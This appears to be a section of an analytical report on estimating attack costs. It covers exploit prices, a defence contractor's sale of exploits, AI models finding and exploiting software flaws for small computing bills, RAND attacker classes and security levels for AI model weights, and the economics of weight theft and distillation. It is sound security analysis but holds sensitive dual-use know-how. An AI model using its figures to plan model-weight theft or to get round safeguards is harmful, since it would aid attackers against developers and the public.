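Most of these influences appear in one recent criminal case. Peter Williams was general manager of Trenchant, a subsidiary of the US defence contractor L3Harris that makes exploits for intelligence agencies in the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In October 2025 he pleaded guilty to theft of trade secrets, having stolen eight exploit components over three years and sold them to a Russian broker. The Department of Justice announced his sentence in February 2026 in *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, which does not name the broker. Zetter's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold Zero Days to Russian Buyer Ordered to Pay* identifies it as Operation Zero.

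The case produced four amounts of money, none of which measures the cost of developing the tools.

| Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|
| About $4 million | The most Williams stood to earn from the contracts |
| $1.3 million | What he received, and later had to forfeit |
| About $35 million | His own estimate of what two of the eight tools were worth |
| $10 million | Further compensation that the court ordered him to pay the two companies |

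The contracts provided for an initial payment for each component and periodic payments for follow-on support. The full $4 million would have come to $500,000 per tool, including that support, but Williams received $1.3 million, or $162,500 per tool. *Confirmed Historical Prices* compares this average with Operation Zero's $20 million offer and treats the ratio, about 1 to 123, as the gap between advertised and real prices. But the $20 million was for a complete chain against a phone, while Williams sold individual components, and the court documents that the Justice Department describes don't specify what those components were for.

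Williams could sell at a low price because his employer had paid for the research. His main risk was getting caught. Zetter reports that he earned more than $2.25 million from Trenchant during the thefts, and he was eventually sentenced to more than seven years in prison and had to pay $11.3 million. He would hardly have accepted $1.3 million if he had foreseen this. The price was an upper bound on what Operation Zero paid for the eight components, but other attackers couldn't count on finding a corrupt manager. The price also leaves out the sanctions that the United States imposed on the broker and its owner over the purchase.

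The Justice Department and Zetter describe the $35 million differently. According to the department's announcement, Williams admitted that his actions caused his employer a $35 million loss. Zetter writes that he told FBI agents he *believed* two of the tools, a quarter of those stolen, were worth about that much, and that prosecutors then used his estimate to seek $35 million in restitution.

Zetter's version is more informative because it explains where the number came from. A tool's value also differs from the loss caused by its theft. Trenchant still had its copies and could keep selling them unless the leak led someone to fix the flaws or deterred customers. The court awarded $10 million. The companies filed their evidence of damage under seal and the planned hearing never took place, so outsiders can't tell how the court arrived at that figure or whether the $35 million was a reasonable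 estimate.

(The two sources also disagree about the $1.3 million, which the department calls a forfeiture and Zetter calls restitution. A forfeiture takes away what an offender gained, while restitution repays what the victims lost. Only the first would suggest that the sum matches what the broker paid.)

At Williams's valuation, the two tools were worth about $17.5 million each, more than a hundred times the average price he received. Both figures could be accurate, because Trenchant could license the same tool to agencies in five countries and support it for years, whereas Operation Zero was buying stolen copies from someone who couldn't openly seek other bids. The tools probably also varied in value. Williams's lawyer told the court that he had sold only those he considered least likely to cause harm, so the average price he received may not be typical of Trenchant's products.

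### Why an exploit's price is not the cost of a breach

Someone who has bought an exploit still has to use it to break into an organization. The Atlantic Council's *A Primer on the Proliferation of Offensive Cyber Capabilities* (2021) counts finding flaws and developing exploits as only one of five pillars of an offensive capability, with others including making malware and building the systems to control it. A speaker on a Lawfare podcast adds that an operation needs someone trained to carry it out. The price of an exploit is therefore not an upper bound on the cost of a breach. In the invented attack-tree example, the gateway exploit accounted for $400,000 of the path's $600,000 cost.

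An exploit's price cannot be a lower bound on attack cost either, because the attacker may not need the exploit. In that example, the cheapest path was a bribe. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Risks of Managing a Purchased Cyber Arsenal* notes that even mature cyber commands and intelligence agencies still mainly use known exploits. These work against any organization that hasn't installed the patch, and attackers can often get them for little or nothing.

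The highest published exploit prices are for phones, but many attackers enter a company through its firewall or remote-access gateway. Trend Micro's *How State-Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter* examined an old price list from the Nvwa Project, a Chinese buyer, and found that flaws in such devices were significantly cheaper than exploits for users' computers and phones. The price of an iPhone exploit is therefore a poor measure of a company's security.

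An attacker can also share the cost of an exploit by hiring a service that uses it. A leaked 2016 price list for Pegasus, the spyware of the Israeli firm NSO Group, gave a setup fee of $500,000 and a charge of $650,000 for the first ten iPhones or Android phones, which comes to $115,000 per phone. A hundred more cost $800,000, or $8,000 each. In September of that year, the exploit broker Zerodium was offering $1.5 million for a single iPhone exploit, so a government could rent access to ten phones for less than Zerodium would pay for one exploit.

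Some contractors sell completed breaches. Files leaked in 2024 from i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor, included a contract to break into Vietnam's Ministry of Economy for $55,000, while access to individual email inboxes cost $10,000 to $75,000. That same year, Crowdfense was offering $5 million to $7 million for an iPhone exploit, around a hundred times the price of the ministry contract. But i-Soon already had staff and tools, and a customer starting without either would have had to pay far more than $55,000.

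## How quickly attack cost estimates go out of date

An estimate of a cipher's strength usually goes out of date because computing gets cheaper or someone finds a better attack. The cost of using an exploit can rise as well as fall, sometimes within days. A patch makes the exploit useless against anyone who installs the patch. Someone else who finds the same flaw may report it to the software's maker, which shortens the time the exploit is useful. If someone publishes working code, any attacker can use it for free against targets that haven't updated. In 2026 AI developers and a British government institute published figures for the cost of the computing a model needs to find flaws and write exploits, and these were far below what brokers pay.

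### Exploit lifetimes before automated search

The best data from before AI models could do this work comes from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study by the research organization RAND of more than 200 zero-day flaws and their exploits from 2002 to 2016. According to Federal Times (2017), the flaws had an average life expectancy of 6.9 years before the public learned of them, and 40% were still unknown at the time of the study. Once someone had found a flaw, the median time to develop a working exploit was 22 days.

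The exploits lasted 6.9 years on average, but their lifetimes varied widely. The Intercept (2017) reports that about a quarter lasted ten years or more and another quarter less than 18 months. Lifetimes were no shorter for severe flaws than for minor ones, or for flaws in popular programs than for those in obscure ones. The spread is close to what a constant yearly risk of expiry would produce. For the same average, the exponential formula that the Toulouse researchers used for attack times puts 20% of exploits below 18 months and 23% above ten years. At that rate, the owner of a stockpile loses about 13% of it each year.

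According to Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, ordinary software updates cause some of these losses and rediscovery causes others, although a second group rarely found the same flaw.

An exploit's lifetime affects cost because an attacker who wants continuous access has to replace exploits that stop working. If an exploit costs $1 million (an invented price) and lasts 6.9 years on average, keeping one available costs about $145,000 a year. If the average lifetime fell to one year, the same access would cost $1 million a year, even though exploits were no harder to make.

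RAND's figures cover only flaws that somebody considered worth turning into exploits, so they may not hold for software flaws in general. The 22 days also exclude the time spent looking for the flaw.

### From patch to exploit

A patch also helps attackers against those who don't install it, because comparing the old and new versions of a program shows where the flaw was. Attackers used to need time to make use of that hint. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, a study by the AI company Anthropic, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) note that the WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft released the relevant patch. They also cite a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, in which 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit. Microsoft's automatic patching service, which they consider one of the faster ones, takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of an organization's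 machines and forces a restart only on day 11.

To find out how much of that delay remains, Xiao and colleagues tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had released only to selected partners, on 21 flaws in the core of Windows. Microsoft had disclosed the flaws in January and February 2026, after the model's training data ended. The researchers gave the model the software before and after each patch, Microsoft's public notice and a test machine, and let it make three attempts at each flaw. It crashed the machine with 18 of the 21, for a total of about $2,200. For eight, it built a complete exploit that gives an ordinary user full control of the computer. Those eight exploits cost $15,700, or about $2,000 each. The longest took about 5.7 hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026).

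Microsoft's notices include a rough forecast of how likely attackers are to exploit each flaw. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws "less likely" or "unlikely". The model produced crashes for 13 of these 14, and a complete exploit for one in the "unlikely" group. A crash is far from a working exploit, so many of the ratings may still be right. But Xiao and colleagues point out that Microsoft calibrated the ratings to human researchers, whose time was expensive.

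### Searching for unknown flaws

Two months earlier, Anthropic had published costs for finding previously unknown flaws. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used the same model to search for flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. About a thousand runs cost under $20,000 in total. The most serious flaw they found was 27 years old and lets an attacker crash a machine over the network. The run that found it cost under $50, but they warn that this figure "only makes sense with full hindsight", since nobody could have known beforehand which run would find the flaw.

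*Exploit brokers pay $500,000 for a WordPress RCE* (2026), published in July by the security company Searchlight Cyber, describes how one of its researchers asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI model, to find a way to take over a WordPress website without logging in. He told it to spend at least six hours, and it found a serious flaw. After about four more hours, it had turned the flaw into a complete takeover. The work used half the weekly allowance of a $200 monthly subscription, which he counted as about $25.

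Searchlight Cyber withheld the exploit's details over a weekend so that site owners could update, but two other teams reconstructed the whole exploit in that time, and further versions then appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub. An exploit that a broker might have bought for $500,000 was free within days, though by then it worked only on sites that hadn't updated.

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a test of a longer part of an attack. The model had to complete 32 steps to take over a simulated company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. In May, AISI reported that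 a newer version completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts.

AISI published no price for these attempts. One widely repeated estimate is $12,500 each, but Crosley explains in *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* that this figure assumes every token costs $125 per million, which is the rate for text the model writes. Text it reads costs only $25 per million. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a better guide, about $85 for a full run by Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model. If Mythos Preview costs five times as much per token and the two models read and write in similar proportions, one of its attempts costs about $425.

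### The cost of a run, a search and an operation

The cost of a successful run leaves out the cost of the failed ones. The security company Irregular, which tests AI models, proposes dividing the total cost of all runs by the number of successes, the same calculation as for repeated bribes in the attack-tree example. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* gives two cases in which this makes a large difference, shown in the last two rows of the table. The table also applies the calculation to the results above.

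| Test | The successful run | Computing per success, including failures |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD flaw | under $50 | under $20,000 |
| Windows exploit from a patch | not published | about $2,000 |
| WordPress exploit | about $25 | unknown |
| Simulated network attack, April | about $425 (estimated) | about $1,400 (estimated) |
| Misused cryptography challenge | $2.87 | $224 |
| Network movement challenge | $7.15 | $965 |

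Successful runs in Irregular's tests also cost less than failed ones, because the model stops when it reaches the goal, while a failed run continues until it hits a limit. In the last row, the average run cost $40.18 and about one run in 24 succeeded.

For OpenBSD, the cost per success depends on what counts as a success. The search also found several dozen less serious problems. If there were 40 findings in all, each cost under $500 on average. Carlini and colleagues directed the runs to different files, starting with the most promising, rather than repeating one task. Another thousand runs might well find less, so spending another $20,000 wouldn't necessarily uncover a flaw as serious as the first.

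The attacker still has to carry out the operation, as with a bought exploit. Xiao and colleagues note that finding targets, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection also take time and money. Their Windows exploits work only for someone who can already run programs on the machine. AISI's simulated attack likewise began inside the network. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system.

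In the attack-tree example, the bribe cost $200,000 in all. If path A's exploit now costs $2,000 instead of $400,000, that path falls to $202,000 and the bribe is still cheaper. If AI also halved the $200,000 cost of evading the monitoring, path A would fall to $102,000 and the system would cost about half as much to break. The published tests provide a lot of evidence about the cost of exploits but very little about the cost of evading monitoring.

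### Objections to the low figures

The $25 spent on computing leaves out expert labour. The Searchlight Cyber researcher wrote detailed instructions based on his experience of how models go wrong, recognised that the first finding mattered, and asked the model to take it further. He then spent a day working out what it had done. If he worked for two days in all at $1,500 a day (both figures are invented), his labour cost $3,000, or 120 times as much as the computing. The $25 would then be a poor estimate of the total, but $3,000 is still less than 1% of the broker's price.

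Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning. They don't say how often this failed, and the engineers could presumably get help from specialists at the company. An outsider would also have to build a test system like Anthropic's, which checks results automatically. Building it is a fixed cost, so it would matter far less to someone who wants hundreds of exploits than to someone who wants one.

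Unreported failures are a more serious problem for the WordPress figure, which comes from one successful attempt. Nobody knows how many other people gave a model a similar task and failed. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, the computing costs $25,000 per success, and the human time would cost much more. Anthropic does disclose some failures, including several thousand runs on Linux that found flaws but produced no exploit that worked over the network. At the OpenBSD average of up to $20 a run, 3,000 such runs would have cost up to $60,000. AISI's result is easier to interpret because AISI reported all ten attempts.

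AI companies may also be selling computing below cost, particularly through subscriptions, and could raise their prices. A tenfold increase would change the conclusion for the OpenBSD search, which would then cost up to $200,000, but not much for the WordPress run at $250 or a Windows exploit at about $20,000. Until prices rise, though, an attacker only has to pay the current price, whether or not the seller is losing money.

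Access may be a bigger obstacle than price. Anthropic's researchers used a model that the public couldn't buy, and they switched off the safeguards when they tested the company's public models. A criminal would have to get past those safeguards or use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. In July AISI found that the best open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. It warned that this didn't show how soon open-weight models would match Mythos Preview.

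Most of the figures come from companies that benefit from them. Anthropic sells AI models, and Searchlight Cyber sells security services. The evidence that the exploits exist is fairly good. Other teams reproduced the WordPress exploit, and Anthropic published cryptographic hashes of its reports on unpatched flaws so that readers can later check that it had them. The costs are harder to check because outsiders can't see the bills. Epoch AI, a research organization that reviewed the sceptics' case, cites the software maker Mozilla, which considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers but said the model found no entirely new kinds of flaw. Mozilla was one of Anthropic's partners, so its assessment isn't fully independent either.

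### Why older tests overestimate the cost

A test result can be out of date within months. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results on 898 known flaws, with two hours allowed for each and some standard defences switched off. Opus 4.6, released in February, exploited 15 of them as intended. Mythos Preview, announced in April, exploited 157. A cost per exploit estimated from the February model's success rate would have been about ten times too high by April, unless the newer model's higher price offset some of the difference. Cheng and colleagues expected models of similar ability to be widely available within 6 to 12 months of their May report.

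Prices for the same work also differ greatly between models. AISI found that Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 on tasks that both always solved. DeepSeek V4-Pro didn't get as far in the simulated network attack, though, so the saving applies only to easier work.

Some estimates were too high from the start because the testers stopped too early. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the token limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. The average run at the higher limit cost only about $10. Raising the limit further doesn't always lower the cost of a success, because each doubling adds about the same amount to the success rate but doubles the cost of a failed run. Suppose a model always spends up to its limit and succeeds 2% of the time with a $1 limit, 20% with $4 and 30%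 with $16 (invented figures). A success then costs $50, $20 and $53 on average. A tester who tried only the $1 limit would overestimate the attacker's cost by a factor of two and a half.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that newer models usually perform better at large compute budgets, solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably. Testing with a fixed compute limit that was adequate for last year's models may therefore underestimate what this year's models can do. In the paper's cyber tests, the model was told whether it had succeeded. Attackers can often learn this too, but checking on a live target may attract attention.

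The savings may shrink on longer tasks. According to The Decoder, AISI found that a model uses millions of tokens on a task that takes a human an hour, and billions on one that takes a week. A 40-hour week is 40 times as long but takes roughly a thousand times as many tokens. At the price of the Opus 4.6 runs, a million tokens cost 85 cents and a billion cost $850. The model is still cheap for a week's work, but if the pattern continued, its cost advantage over a human would be much smaller on a year-long project.

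### Defenders run the same searches

Software makers can pay for these searches too, and the flaws they repair are no longer there for attackers to find. How much this helps depends on how reliably a search finds a given flaw. Suppose each search finds it with probability *p*, independently of the others, and the maker runs *n* searches and repairs whatever it finds. The chance that the attacker's own search then finds the flaw unrepaired is

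*p*(1 − *p*)^*n*

Suppose one search has a 90% chance of finding an easy flaw (*p* = 0.9) and a 10% chance of finding a hard one (*p* = 0.1). If the maker searches once and fixes what it finds, the attacker's chance falls from 90% to 9% for the easy flaw, but only from 10% to 9% for the hard one. After five searches by the maker, the attacker's chance is below 1 in 100,000 for the easy flaw and still about 6% for the hard one. Defensive searching therefore first removes the flaws that are cheapest to find, and an attacker has to pay more for each flaw that remains.

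The test results suggest that many flaws are easy in this sense. Xiao and colleagues gave Mythos Preview 50 attempts at each of 18 patched flaws in the Firefox browser, and for seven of them it produced a crash on every attempt. But the model had the patch to work from, and finding an unknown flaw is harder.

If attackers and defenders use similar models, they should also find the same flaws more often than people did in RAND's data. Exploits would then have shorter lives, and an intelligence agency would need to replace those in its stockpile more often. Keeping permanent access could therefore become more expensive even as new exploits become cheaper to make.

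Repairs take longer than searches, however. When Carlini and colleagues published in April, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws the model had found. Anthropic was paying professionals to check reports before sending them on, to avoid flooding maintainers. Until the repairs arrive, an attacker with a similar model can find the same flaws. Each repair also gives attackers a starting point for the $2,000 kind of exploit, so a wave of patches helps organizations that install them at once but hurts those that take a month. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more in the long run but think attackers could have the advantage at first.

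Defence includes investigating intrusions as well as searching for flaws. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compared AI models on attack exercises and on investigations of past intrusions. It found that spending more on computation improved attack performance but affected investigations differently, so a company can't assume that the same money would improve its investigations by as much.

Broker prices could eventually show which effect is stronger, but there is little sign of change so far. Crowdfense's highest offer for an iPhone exploit was the same in 2026 as in 2024, though a steady price could also mean that cheaper searches and scarcer flaws are cancelling each other out. If cheaper searches are producing many more usable exploits, the prices actually paid should fall first for programs like WordPress, whose code anyone can download and search, but few of those prices are public.

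## Attacker budgets in security levels for AI model weights

No broker publishes a price for stealing an AI model's weights. The RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) instead uses the attacker's resources to define five classes of attack operation, called operational capacities, and a level of protection to match each. The people, time and budget in the table are rough upper limits for a single operation.

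| Class | Typical operation | People | Time | Budget | Already in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempt | 1, with some professional expertise | Days | $1,000 | Nothing |
| OC2 | Opportunistic professional attack | 1, broadly capable | Weeks | $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure |
| OC3 | Crime syndicate or insider | 10 experienced professionals | Months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access |
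| OC4 | Standard operation by a leading cyber power | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, intercepted communications |
| OC5 | Top-priority operation by a top cyber power | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built over decades |

According to Nevo and colleagues, the top cyber powers can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but reserve OC5 operations for a handful of priorities.

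Some of these budgets would barely cover wages. Paying a hundred people $100,000 each for a year would leave nothing of a $10 million budget for exploits or bribes. The budgets make more sense as extra spending by an institution that already has tools and perhaps staff.

The steps between classes are also large. The budget rises a hundredfold from OC4 to OC5, so a company that can withstand a $10 million operation can't tell from the scale how it would fare against a $100 million one.

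OC3 includes both a gang with $1 million and a senior researcher who decides to steal the weights, even though the researcher may have no team and hardly any money. Nevo and colleagues group them because a company has to invest about as much to defend against either, although some of the defences differ.

### From attack routes to security levels

To decide what protection each class calls for, Nevo and colleagues compiled 38 attack routes in nine categories, ranging from stolen passwords to military takeover. They included a route if they found evidence that attackers had used it successfully. They also included some routes that were new but likely, according to most of the experts who commented, and a few that several experts said had worked in practice, though there was no public evidence.

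RAND (2024) describes interviews with 32 experts, including 14 from leading AI companies, six government security specialists and six from the security industry. The experts rated how feasible each attack route is for each class of attacker, on a scale from 1 (up to a 20% chance of success) to 5 (more than 80%), with each step covering 20 percentage points. The published scores are rough averages. Most experts commented on only a minority of the routes, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers. The researchers disregarded any opinion that known cases contradicted.

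| Route | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using flaws that already have a patch | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and using a single zero-day | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting an agent hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Reaching a network with no outside connection | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Nevo and colleagues then collected defences and assigned them to five security levels, SL1 to SL5. They treated a score of 1 as infeasible and placed the defence against each attack route at the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 on that route. So defences against a single zero-day start at SL2, against bribery at SL3 and against planted employees at SL4. They adjusted the result after further rounds of consultation, for instance by adding overlapping defences in case one fails.

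A system at SL3 can "likely thwart" OC3 attackers, and one at SL4 can likely thwart most OC4 operations. SL5 requires only that someone could plausibly claim the system would thwart most OC5 operations.

A score of 1 covers any chance of success from zero to one in five, so treating it as infeasible can hide a real risk. Nine routes score 1 for OC3 attackers and higher for a state (eight, according to the report's text). If an OC3 attacker had an independent 10% chance with each of the nine, it would succeed with at least one 61% of the time. The true chances may be close to zero, but one can't tell from the scores.

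### Why a budget class is not a price

Each score is the estimated chance that one operation using one route succeeds against an average technology company. The experts assumed the company had only widely available security, roughly SL1, plus any defence the route is meant to overcome. They counted a route as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if further steps remained.

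A score therefore doesn't give the probability of theft. A theft that requires three steps in a row, each with a 60% chance of success, succeeds 22% of the time. If the attacker has three independent methods, each with a 60% chance, and needs only one to work, the theft succeeds 94% of the time. A company with better security than average would need new scores for either calculation.

The scores reflect attackers' willingness as well as their capability, because the experts also had to consider whether an attacker would go ahead given the costs and risks. Military takeover scores only 2 for OC5 even though plenty of armies could seize an office, presumably because few governments would order it.

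RAND chose the $10 million budget to describe a kind of attacker. The figure does not measure the cost of a break-in, and RAND did not derive it from actual break-ins. RAND then asked experts what such an attacker could do, and they disagreed most about the classes of state attackers.

The security levels test whether an attacker with a given budget could afford to steal the weights, but they rely on expert opinion instead of a measured cost. An SL4 rating means experts expect the system to stop most $10 million operations. The rating doesn't establish $10 million as a lower bound on attack cost, since a few such operations may still succeed, and a cheaper one might too.

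### The same classes applied to know-how

Another RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), applies the classes to the techniques and know-how used to build models. It keeps the definitions of OC1 to OC5 unchanged, including their budgets, and matches them with five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5.

Six of the 44 attack routes listed are new, such as drawing out information in conversation or looking over someone's shoulder. Limits on outgoing data can slow the theft of a huge weights file, but they do little to protect some valuable techniques that take only a few sentences to explain. The main defence for these techniques is to divide knowledge among employees so that few know everything.

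Stolen weights give the thief a working model immediately, whereas a stolen technique can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, but only if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. A company might therefore protect the two differently, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that aims for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its techniques.

The new scores may not mean the same as the old ones. Twenty experts answered yes or no on whether each route was feasible, and the researchers converted their combined answers to the five-point scale. If all 20 believed that a route had a 55% chance of success and answered yes, the route would presumably score a 5, while the 2024 method would give it a 3. Elsewhere the report describes the experts as rating each route from 1 to 5, which leaves the meaning of the scores unclear.

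The workshop behind the ratings took place in May 2025, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published the report in July 2026. Between those dates, AI models became much better at finding and exploiting flaws. In a September report on misuse of its models, Anthropic (2026) argues that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-sponsored operations and individuals.

RAND classifies an operation by its capability, so its definitions can accommodate this change. One person who uses AI to do the work of ten experts for several months belongs in OC3. But RAND's examples of OC1 include many hobbyist hackers, so a company that relied on the examples could choose a security level that is too low.

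### Which attackers Anthropic plans for

Anthropic states which attackers its model-weight protections are and aren't designed to stop. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the company's risk assessment, explains that the current standard, ASL-3, covers cybercriminal groups, hacktivists and corporate espionage. It excludes sophisticated insiders and states that use new chains of zero-day exploits. AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, a summary of an earlier policy, likewise describes ASL-3 as protection against non-state attackers. In RAND's terms, Anthropic claims to withstand the outside attackers in OC3 but not all the insiders, which is slightly less than SL3 requires.

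Anthropic also states that no leading AI developer, itself included, can currently withstand the attackers it excludes. This is one company's opinion of its competitors, but it agrees with RAND's assessment two years earlier. Nevo and colleagues wrote that nobody could then feasibly protect an internet-connected model from the most capable attackers, and that the necessary measures might take about five years to develop and install.

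Outsiders can't easily check even the narrower claim. According to rud.is, Anthropic lists ten controls, such as requiring two people to approve access to the weights, but has redacted the caveats on six of them without saying which six.

Anthropic's earlier commitments were firmer. It describes its original 2023 policy as a set of if-then commitments, under which a model with certain dangerous capabilities would require stricter safeguards, including some against weight theft. If Anthropic couldn't put them in place in time, it had to pause. GovAI's analysis, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explains that Anthropic now thinks some commitments, including protection at one of RAND's levels, make sense only if other companies match them, because it might otherwise fall behind. The version in force since July, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

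Comparing attack costs gives some support to this position. Suppose two companies have equally capable models, and stealing the weights would cost $1 billion at one and $10 million at the other (invented figures). A state that wants such a model can get it for $10 million. The first company's security still protects its own business, but it doesn't make the capability any more expensive to steal.

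### What the weights are worth to a thief

The security levels describe what attackers can afford. To apply the deterrence test, a defender also has to estimate what the weights are worth to an attacker. Stolen weights are worth only their advantage over the attacker's best alternative, which could be training a similar model, paying for access to the original, copying it through its outputs, or waiting for an open-weight model.

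Training costs give one estimate of that advantage. RAND cites $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both announced in 2023. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported $5.6 million in computing costs for the final training run of its V3 model, excluding earlier research and experiments.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also cite a January 2025 estimate by outside analysts that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware and around $1.6 billion in total capital spending on servers. Someone who stole a single finished model would avoid paying for the final training run and some of the research behind it, but would still need hardware to run the model, so $1.6 billion is far more than the thief would save.

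Training costs for the largest models have probably risen a lot since 2023. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that training computation grows roughly fivefold a year, though cost should grow more slowly because computing gets cheaper. Starting from Gemini Ultra's $200 million, costs would reach $800 million in two years if they doubled annually, or $1.8 billion if they tripled. Both growth rates are illustrative and don't come from actual bills.

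If an OC5 operation spends its full $1 billion and has a 50% chance of success, the weights would have to be worth $2 billion for the attacker to break even, leaving aside the risk of being caught. That is more than either training cost. An OC4 operation that spends $10 million to save $800 million breaks even with a 1.25% chance of success. On these figures, avoiding the cost of training might not justify a state's most expensive kind of operation, but it would easily justify a standard one with even a small chance of success.

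The saving also shrinks as training methods improve. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the computation needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that continues and the price of computing stays the same, matching a model that cost *C* to train will cost, after *t* months,

*C* × 2^(−*t*/8)

Someone who knew the improved methods could then match a model that cost $800 million for about $280 million after one year and $100 million after two.

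A country that can't get enough advanced chips might be unable to train such a model at any price. Stealing one would give it those capabilities sooner than waiting for an open-weight model to match them. AISI found in July that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, which suggests how much time theft could save. If the delay is six months, the $1 billion operation breaks even only if each month of early use is worth about $333 million. A $10 million operation with a 20% chance of success breaks even at a little over $8 million a month.

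These calculations assume that the thief gets the weights on release day. A thief who gets them while the company is still testing the model gains more time, and one who keeps access can also steal its successor. If an open model is already as good, however, the thief gains nothing. The site rud.is says the open-weight GLM 5.3 is as capable as Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5, but gives no test results to support this.

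Military and intelligence value is harder to express in money, although broker prices for exploits can be used to estimate one part of it. If an agency used a stolen model to write 100 exploits that it would otherwise have bought for $500,000 each (invented figures), it would save $50 million, less its staff's time and a comparatively small computing bill. Surveillance and weapons research have no comparable price list, and a government might value them far more highly.

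Paid access is an imperfect substitute for stolen weights in such uses, because the provider can monitor requests, refuse them or close the account. In April 2026, according to rud.is, contractors at data-labelling firms obtained a key that gave them about two weeks' access to models including Mythos Preview. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it, but couldn't have disabled a stolen copy of the weights.

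A thief would also escape restrictions that paying customers face. Anthropic's publicly released Fable 5 has the same weights as the invitation-only Mythos 5, but has classifiers that block more requests. Anyone who stole the weights could run them without those classifiers.

### Copying a model through its outputs

An attacker can also get much of a model's ability through distillation, which means training a second model on the first one's answers. Anthropic's risk report counts a distillation attack as successful if the attacker collects about 10,000 or more transcripts and they produce a real improvement in areas the report considers high-risk, such as coding and hacking. If each transcript cost $10, an invented figure, 10,000 would cost $100,000, a tenth of the OC3 budget. The copy may be weaker than the original, in which case stealing the weights would gain the attacker only the difference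 in ability.

Nevo and colleagues gave distillation a score of 2 for OC3 and OC4 and 3 for OC5, and warned that such attacks could change very quickly. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic has accused several Chinese AI companies, including Moonshot and DeepSeek, of copying its models. If the accusations are correct, private companies are already doing something that the experts in 2024 gave at most a 40% chance of success for any attacker below OC5.

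Anthropic tries to make its outputs less useful for training. It shows customers a summary of the model's reasoning, and a smaller model shortens some of the text produced between actions. The company tested these measures by training other models on its own transcripts. The measures clearly reduced how much those models improved at coding and hacking, but results in biology were mixed. According to rud.is, Anthropic describes the measures as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to bypass them.

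Better defences against distillation could increase the incentive to steal the weights. Anthropic expects this as those defences improve and checks on customers become stricter, because both make it more expensive to get the model's abilities in other ways. Suppose a distilled copy gives an attacker 70% of the value of a $500 million model (invented figures). Stealing the weights would then gain the attacker another $150 million. If a new defence cuts the copy's value to 20% of the model's, the same theft would gain another $400 million, so the weights need stronger protection than before.

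## Why cost estimates become unreliable against state attackers

The break-even calculations for stolen weights assumed that an operation costs its full budget, whether $10 million or $1 billion. A state may spend far less on any one theft because it has already paid for most of what it needs. It may also know an attack route that nobody has listed, or find an employee who will help without payment. Some deterrents, such as the fear of losing a secret method, have no market price.

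### Tools the state already owns

Analysts often estimate the cost of an attack by looking up what its parts would cost to buy or develop. RAND gives the example of a $500,000 exploit for the Chrome browser and warns that such figures mislead when the attacker is a state. States keep and reuse their tools, so the marginal cost of an attack is much lower than the cost of developing everything from scratch and then carrying out the attack.

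Suppose an agency spends $60 million on tools, uses them against 100 targets and spends another $0.3 million per target (invented figures). The table shows three ways to calculate the cost of an attack, and how each result changes if the tools cost $90 million instead.

| | Tools cost $60 million | Tools cost $90 million |
|---|---|---|
| One target, starting from nothing | $60.3 million | $90.3 million |
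| Average over 100 targets | $0.9 million | $1.2 million |
| One more target | $0.3 million | $0.3 million |

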